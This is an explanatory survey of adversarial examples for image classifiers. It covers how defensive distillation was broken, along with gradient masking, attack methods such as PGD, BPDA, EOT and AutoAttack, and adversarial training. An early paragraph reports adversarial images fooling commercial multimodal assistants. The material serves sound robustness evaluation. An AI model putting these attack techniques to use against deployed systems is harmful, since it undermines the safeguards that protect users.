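# New defences for machine-learning classifiers after earlier ones were broken, and whether they hold

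## Adversarial examples and the first prominent defence to fail

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a file as "malware" or "harmless". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that barely visible changes could alter a network's answer on every image they tried.

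The problem of adversarial examples is still unsolved. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used only basic, long-known techniques to make commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 misread images. Their success rates ranged from 22% to 100% over hundreds of attacks.

### What a classifier computes

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey image and three per pixel in a colour one. From that list it computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

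pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities sum to 1, and the classifier outputs the most probable class. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives the leading class a probability of 99.3%.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each weight or pixel value changes. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

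Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits and is now an easy test. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, and researchers generally use a version with 1,000 classes.

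Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast attack and a reason why such attacks work. Their fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. On one ImageNet photograph, a shift equal to the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image changed the classifier's answer. Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has size 0.1. If each number moves by 0.031 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by about 9.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by less than 0.2.

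Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this difference on MNIST. Their classifier still identified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got every digit wrong when the changes were deliberately chosen, with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation.

### Threat models and the two accuracies

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, a statement of which attacker it is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

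An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

A perturbation budget, ε, usually defines the attacker's capabilities. It is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated norm. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L∞, which lets the attacker move each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Real attackers need not respect any such limit (a malware author only needs the program to keep working), and Carlini and colleagues concede that these threat models are highly limited. They defend the models as a minimum, since a system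 that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Researchers may learn something useful from an attack that exceeds the stated budget, but such an attack does not count as breaking the defence.

Attackers range from white-box attackers, who know the model's weights and the whole defence, to query-only attackers, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, which may be probabilities or only a label. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and no one can extract it by sending queries. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

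Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. In principle, an input should count as robust only if the model classifies every allowed variation of it correctly, but there are too many to check. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may shift by up to 8 whole steps either way, there are around 10³⁷⁸⁰ variations. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore run the best attack they have and report the accuracy that remains. This is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more errors.

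### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation showed how far such a number can fall. Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a small one. The large network labels the training data with its own probabilities, and the small network trains on those instead of on class names alone. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the same procedure to resist attack rather than to compress, with two networks of the same shape.

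The method relies on a constant T, the temperature, which divides the logits inside the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A high temperature flattens the probabilities. For example, with two classes and a logit gap of 5, the leading class gets 99.3% at T = 1 but 51.2% at T = 100. The defender then proceeds as follows.

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
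2. Run that network over the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Put the second network into use with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to help. First, probabilities carry more information than labels. A badly written 7 might come out as 60% a seven and 40% a one, and a network trained on those probabilities is less likely to be overconfident, so its output should vary more smoothly around the training images. Second, they showed that, for given logits, the slope of each probability with respect to each pixel shrinks as T grows. They expected the weights to retain this low sensitivity after step 4, but said this needed further formal analysis.

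The defence's test results looked excellent. Each network was tested with 900 targeted attempts using the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. This attack uses the network's gradients to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, pushes those pixels to an extreme value, and stops after 112 changes if it has not succeeded.

| Distillation temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
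|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature, but the gradients nearly vanished. At T = 100, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They wrote that if an attacker knew about the defence, "it is not clear how he could exploit this".

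### Why the gradients vanished

The argument from slopes holds only if the logits stay fixed, but training changes them. In step 3 the softmax divides every logit by T, so the second network has to produce logits about T times larger to reach the same confidence as an ordinary network. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the logits large. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the effect on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

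In the two-class example, a logit gap of 5 gives the losing class a probability of about 0.0067. The slope of the winning probability with respect to the gap is about 0.0066, which is small but large enough for an attacker to use. Distillation at T = 100 increases the gap to about 500 and reduces the losing probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. These networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The slope also becomes zero. Because the slope is a factor in the gradient for every pixel, those gradients become zero too, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

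But the adversarial examples still exist. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so the network gives every image the same label at T = 1 as at T = 100. An image that fools the network at one temperature therefore fools it at the other, and the gradients at T = 100 are usable.

Carlini and Wagner therefore modified the saliency map attack to divide the logits by T before the softmax and use the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels, scoring each pixel individually by what it adds to the target class minus what it adds to the others. Against a network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undefended network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed to change more pixels. Carlini and Wagner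 warn that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation gave any protection.

### Stronger attacks and a loose end

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, cutting its success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5%. This added little, since that attack also depends on the gradient that distillation had driven to zero. However, when Carlini and Wagner tried the same division by T on the fast gradient sign method, the attack still failed, and they could not explain why.

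They settled the larger question with better attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, search for a change δ to the image x that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(largest other logit − target logit, 0)

The term f is positive while another class scores higher than the target class and zero otherwise. The attacker tunes the constant c to find the smallest change that works. Because f uses the logits directly, a saturated softmax cannot make its gradient vanish. Carlini and Wagner built one attack for each of the three norms, and all three succeeded in 100% of targeted attempts against distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

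The 100% success rate counts an attack as successful however large the change, so the distances are more informative. On CIFAR-10 with a randomly chosen target class, the average L∞ change rose from 0.013 without distillation to 0.023 with it. Distillation therefore made the attack somewhat harder, but 0.023 is still inside the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. On MNIST the average rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. Most tellingly, when Carlini and Wagner raised the temperature T from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the success rate of the old saliency map attack fell sharply, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but the average L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example that the new attack could find had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

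Attackers could defeat distillation without access to the network's weights. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack in which the attacker queries the network, trains a substitute on its answers, runs the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, and submits the results to the real network. The attack worked against networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, although the fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to the distilled network with full access to its weights. A white-box attacker knows everything that a query-only attacker knows, so the failure of the direct attack makes sense only if distillation had damaged the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. This pattern is now known as gradient masking.

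In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that diagnosis and agreed that attackers could now evade the original method. Their revised version added an "outlier" class for inputs the network was uncertain about. They tested it only on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner argued in their first short paper that stopping the saliency map attack showed very little about how a defence would handle other attacks, because nobody had claimed that this attack was the best possible. They concluded that a designer who sees an attack fail should find out why, and whether a small change to the attack would make it work. In this case the attack failed because of a constant factor of about 100, which anyone who had read the description of the defence could divide out.

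The replacement defences included training on attacked examples, detectors that reject suspicious inputs, and monitors that look for attacks in a user's queries. Others cleaned the input with transformations or generative models, randomly changed the input or the model, combined several models in an ensemble, or took a vote over noisy copies of the input, with a proof of robustness. Later defences filtered the inputs and outputs of language models.

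## What an optimal attack is and how it is approximated

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that distillation itself had disabled. A sound test would use the most damaging change that the threat model allows. For an input x with correct class y, an optimal attack solves this problem:

maximise error(F(x + δ), y) over every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which x + δ is a valid input

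Here F is the complete defended system, meaning the classifier and anything the defender has added, such as an input filter, a detector or a source of random numbers. The error is 1 if F gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. If F uses randomness, the error is the probability of a wrong answer. If F includes a detector, the attacker must also avoid rejection. The true robust accuracy is one minus the average of this maximum error over the test inputs. An attacker who targets only part of F is solving a different problem, so the attacker's failure is weak evidence that the whole system is robust.

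An attacker can also look for the smallest change to an input that causes an error. The input is robust at budget ε exactly when that smallest change is larger than ε.

### A case with an exact solution

For a linear classifier, anyone can work out the optimal attack by hand. Suppose the classifier computes w·x, a weighted sum of the input values, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. For an input whose correct answer is "yes", the sum is also the margin, the amount by which the classifier is right. Under the L∞ norm the attacker may move each value by up to ε. Moving value i by δᵢ changes the sum by wᵢδᵢ, and the most harmful choice is δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the sum by ε|wᵢ|. The values do not interact, so the attacker makes the worst choice for each one separately:

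worst-case margin = w·x − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + …

With w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the margin is 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.32, and ‖w‖₁ is 1.0. At ε = 0.30 the worst-case margin is 0.32 − 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.02, so no allowed change can alter the answer. At ε = 0.35 it is −0.03, and the input (0.25, 0.55, 0.05) is misclassified. The calculation covers every allowed change, so it can prove that no attack succeeds as well as find one that does.

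The fast gradient sign method makes this change, so on a linear classifier a single step is optimal. Under L2, however, the best attack moves the input directly against w, and the margin falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w, which is about 0.62 here. No change shorter than about 0.52 can then make the classifier mislabel the same input.

### How close attacks come on deep networks

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which output max(s, 0) for an incoming sum s. A unit is "on" when s is positive and "off" otherwise. If the attacker knew which units would be on, the network would reduce to a linear function and the best change would be easy to compute. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given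 budget is NP-complete. They showed that such a network can compute any logical formula, so a method that always found adversarial examples could also solve a hard class of logic problems. No known method solves every problem in this class in time polynomial in the problem's size. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, solved the problem exactly for some small networks. They first bound each unit's incoming sum s between a lowest value l and a highest value u. If the two bounds have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off. Otherwise, they describe its output t with a yes-or-no variable a:

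t ≥ 0, t ≥ s, t ≤ u·a, t ≤ s − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1

The constraints force t to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal s when a = 1. A solver searches over these variables until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. When the budget is small, few units are undecided and need a yes-or-no variable. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 did at ε = 0.1.

Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact answer with the result of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, described in the next part of this section. The four MNIST networks below have the same design, but each was trained for a different budget.

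| L∞ budget | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At the largest budget, robust accuracy measured with PGD was 60.8%, while the true figure was 51.0%. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the budget.

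Other researchers compared distances instead of error rates. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did so for an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. Where the solver finished, the smallest L∞ change that fooled the network was on average about 12% smaller than the one the Carlini–Wagner attack had found. In many cases the gap was 30% or 40%, because the attack had settled in a local minimum, where no small step helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Starting the attack from random points did not help much. Marro and Lombardi did better by running six attacks plus random noise and keeping the closest adversarial example. Their distances averaged about 4% above the exact minimum on MNIST and 2% above it on CIFAR-10.

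These results are encouraging, but they come from small or weak classifiers. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites an earlier exact method that could take hours to check one input on a network with 300 hidden units. Tjeng and colleagues handled a CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 units, but it misclassified 73% of unaltered images. Faster methods can prove that no adversarial example lies within some distance, but the true minimum may be much larger. It lies somewhere between the proven distance and the distance found by an attack such as PGD. On ten MNIST digits, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports proven distances 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those PGD found, for networks with ordinary training or training on attacked examples.

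All these networks also had usable gradients, but many defences do not. Attackers have developed a separate technique for each way a gradient can fail.

### Projected gradient descent

Under the L∞ norm, the fast gradient sign method is optimal only when the model is linear. A deep network's gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at first may soon stop raising it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

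1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget, by clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often for hundreds of rounds, and try again from other random starting points.

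Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

The attacker still has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts, and poor choices make a defence look stronger than it is. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) cut the measured accuracy of one ensemble from 48% to 26% just by tripling the step size.

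### The Carlini–Wagner margin loss

PGD also needs a loss to increase. The usual choice is the loss used in training, called the cross-entropy. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the other classes i

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms vanish. This happened with distillation, and it can also happen unintentionally. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value until they divided its logits by a constant.

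The Carlini–Wagner loss removes this obstacle by skipping the probabilities. In its untargeted form it is

(largest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the correct class)

The Carlini–Wagner loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so increasing it brings the attacker closer to a misclassification. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and extreme scaling can cause numerical problems. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and call the result the difference of logits ratio. For logits of 10, 7 and 2, with the first class correct, the Carlini–Wagner loss is −3 and the ratio is −3/8. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes the loss to −300 but leaves the ratio unchanged.

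The choice of loss affects the measured robust accuracy. Croce and Hein ran the same search on 43 models and found an average of 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.5% with the ratio loss.

### Attacking through steps that have no useful gradient

Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as a filter that rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the slope is zero and PGD cannot move. Over larger distances, however, the output rises as fast as the input.

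*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses this fact. The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Run the input through the real defence, including the awkward step g, and compute the loss.
2. Work back from the loss towards the pixels to get the gradient, but at g use the slope of a smooth function that behaves similarly.
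3. Give the resulting gradient to PGD or another attack.

Many filters return an image close to the one they received, so the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image g(x) and applies it to x. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. The real component must stay in place for step 1. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in there too, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

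### Averaging over randomness

Randomness creates a different difficulty. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average. Write f_r for the classifier when its random draw is r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n independent draws:

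∇E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇L(f_rⱼ(x), y)

The attacker resamples the defence's randomness at every step of PGD. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 samples per step gave useful gradients against one randomised network, while Tramèr and colleagues used 40 against another defence. For a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

A third problem arises when a defence runs a long optimisation before it classifies, for instance to find the most natural-looking image near the input. Gradients passed through hundreds of optimisation steps tend to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid this by reparameterisation. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the defence's optimisation, g, leaves unchanged, and then searches over z. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker doesn't need a gradient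 through g.

### AutoAttack

These techniques leave many settings to the person running the attack, who is often also the designer of the defence. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, removes that choice, along with the reliance on a single method. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy**, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
- **APGD with a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio**, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.
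- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error and also tries nine target classes.
- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries, so it can expose defences that merely hide their gradients.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole range of allowed perturbations. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it returns to the best point found so far, so it explores widely at first and then refines its best result.

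FAB comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which reports that the attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the smallest successful change.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

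*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) supports using several attacks together. It ran 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks and scored each against the smallest change that any of them had found for each image. None scored 100%, although the best L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 reached 97.6%. How well an attack performs can also depend on its implementation. An L1 version of APGD scored 90.9% in its original code but 26% in another library, where the default five random starts used up the allowed queries.

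### The 2018 study of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA and reparameterisation while examining nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences that claimed white-box robustness without proving it, and tested each under its own threat model. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design inherently causes it, and they distinguish three kinds.

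| Kind of masking | Cause | Defences | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A non-differentiable step or numerical instability makes the gradient missing or wrong | 3 | BPDA |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence draws random numbers for each input | 2 | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence runs a long chain of computations | 2 | Reparameterisation or BPDA |

Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that masked gradients, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9% when each defence was used alone. The seventh, a generative defence tested on MNIST, kept 55% accuracy. They showed that a perfect version of it would have had no robustness, and that it survived partly because its optimisation was imprecise. The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained the classifier on attacked examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce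 the robustness their designers had claimed.

The study also defined an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using full knowledge of how it works and obeying no limits except those in the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must design the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to test data, which a designer should not use while still adjusting the model. They also reject artificial limits on computing effort, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

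### The 2020 study of thirteen defences

Designers followed part of this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the new defences were robust as a result, they selected thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose each to illustrate a different idea and dropped none after seeing the results.

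For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down why it might still fail, tested those guesses and built an attack from what they learned. They also recorded their failed attempts, because earlier studies had usually shown only the final attack, so readers learned little about how to find one.

The attacks circumvented all thirteen defences, though they did not reduce every model's accuracy to zero and were not meant to. Most of the defences left a model no more robust than a comparable undefended one, but a few still added some robustness. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

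Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, because they thought earlier evaluations had failed through misuse of existing ones. Many designers had copied an adaptive attack from a paper about a different defence. Some had ignored the defence's randomness or stopped PGD after a few steps. Others had built attacks so complicated that the parts interfered with one another. One team had summed four losses, two of them non-differentiable. Tramèr and colleagues instead started from a high-confidence adversarial example and used a simple search back towards the original image, which reduced accuracy to below 1%.

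A subtler mistake was to choose a loss that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success. One defence scored an input with a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. Even a perfect optimiser could have failed with this loss, because raising every score equally would increase it without changing the chosen class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, maximising its lead over the others, and cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

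Tramèr and colleagues' main lesson is that an adaptive attack should be as simple as possible and made for the particular defence. It should start as plain gradient descent on the whole system, and the attacker should add a component only to overcome a difficulty that has appeared. They advise against reusing their own attacks as templates, since for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that they had broken completely, and they conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand.

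### Warning signs of a weak attack

A researcher cannot usually compute the optimal attack, but can check whether the results are consistent with a good approximation to it. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking:

- **A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.** An iterative attack has more chances to improve, so it has probably become stuck.
- **A query-only attack does better than a white-box one.** As with defensive distillation, the gradients are probably misleading.
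- **Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.** If 100,000 random samples within the budget include an adversarial example, a working gradient attack should have found one.
- **A larger budget does not increase the success rate.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one, which also adds many others.
- **An attack without any limit fails on some inputs.** With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.

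One defence in the 2020 study reportedly had nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. A deterministic classifier must then give every image the same answer, so its accuracy can be no higher than 10%.

Tramèr and colleagues found other signs that an attack is weaker than it could be. If more steps or restarts keep lowering the classifier's accuracy, the attack has not converged. A large gap between two losses that normally perform alike may indicate a bug. In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and the code was found to omit the sign operation in step 3.

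A defence can pass these checks and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the evaluation of a detector that reportedly caught 71% of attacks, yet their attack reduced its detection rate to zero. When they could not break a defence completely, they used several kinds of evidence to decide whether to stop. They reduced the robust accuracy of one classifier with detectors from 30% to 11%, but doubling the PGD steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple and showed no sign of masking, so they thought a much stronger attack was unlikely, though they had no proof that none existed.

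## Training on attacked examples as the standard of comparison

In the 2018 study of nine defences, Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the two that trained the classifier on attacked examples. That method, adversarial training, has since become researchers' standard for judging other defences.

### Running the attack during training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem for CIFAR-10 as

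min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section, with the training loss in place of the error. The trainer approximates this maximum with PGD. Each training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of images, hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, usually for ten steps of 2/255.
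2. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

Each new batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. A network trained only on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to handle those and remain vulnerable to others.

Many researchers, including Bartoldson and colleagues, train with a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy.

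The inner attack adds a lot of computation to training. If one forward pass through the network counts as one unit, an ordinary training step takes about 3 units, one for the forward pass and two for the gradient with respect to the weights. In adversarial training, each PGD step takes 2 units, because a gradient with respect to the pixels alone requires less computation. Ten steps take 20, and TRADES needs one more pass over the clean images. The weight update then takes 6 because it handles two versions of every image. The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary training step.

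### Why later attacks did not break it

An adversarially trained classifier is an ordinary network with different weights. It has no filter, randomness or extra component to interfere with the gradient, so an attacker can run PGD on it directly. The trainer has already run much the same attack many times and adjusted the weights to resist it. Defensive distillation, by contrast, mainly changed the scale of the logits.

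For the linear classifier from the previous section, adversarial training adjusts the weights to directly raise the worst-case margin, w·x − ε‖w‖₁. A weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the margin than the attacker can take away through it. This works against the weakness that Goodfellow and colleagues described, in which many tiny changes to the input add up.

Adversarial training has lasted better than some later defences based on other ideas on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack and also records the results of stronger attacks. An adversarially trained model from 2018, by Madry and colleagues, still has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, while a later model based on clustering has 0.00% and another that regularises the network's gradients has 0.26%.

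Adversarial training can still go wrong if the attack used in training, such as PGD, is weak, because the network can lower its training loss by making the attack fail. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES masks gradients under some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate. Adversarially trained models therefore need the same checks as any other defence.

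### The best result on CIFAR-10

As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues held first place on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) noted that the newest model on the leaderboard still dated from 2024.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million more with image-generating models. They trained their network on about 500 million synthetic examples, some of them repeats, along with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Using the same amount of computation as the previous record, they also trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it still beat that record by about one percentage point, so size alone did not explain the gain.

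Two later designs appeared to do better. One of them, MeanSparse, adds an operator to the record network after training, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get past the operator reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy of the network without the operator.

The more recent claim comes from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026). Wang replaced the last layer of the record network with one that measures how far an image's internal features lie from a reference point for each class, and calculates those points partly from the network's provisional answers on the current batch. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the design obfuscates gradients, and therefore built attacks on two smoother stand-in models, tried the results on the real one, and added the query-only Square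 Attack. This is a reasonable start, but these attacks were slightly weaker than AutoAttack against the original network, leaving it with 74.1% accuracy rather than 73.71%. A better attack could easily erase a gain of 2.3 points, as happened with MeanSparse, so 73.71% remains the safer figure to compare against.

Robust accuracy is much lower on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RobustBench lists a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%, from a model with 75.22% clean accuracy.

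### The remaining gap to people

To find out whether more computing power would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

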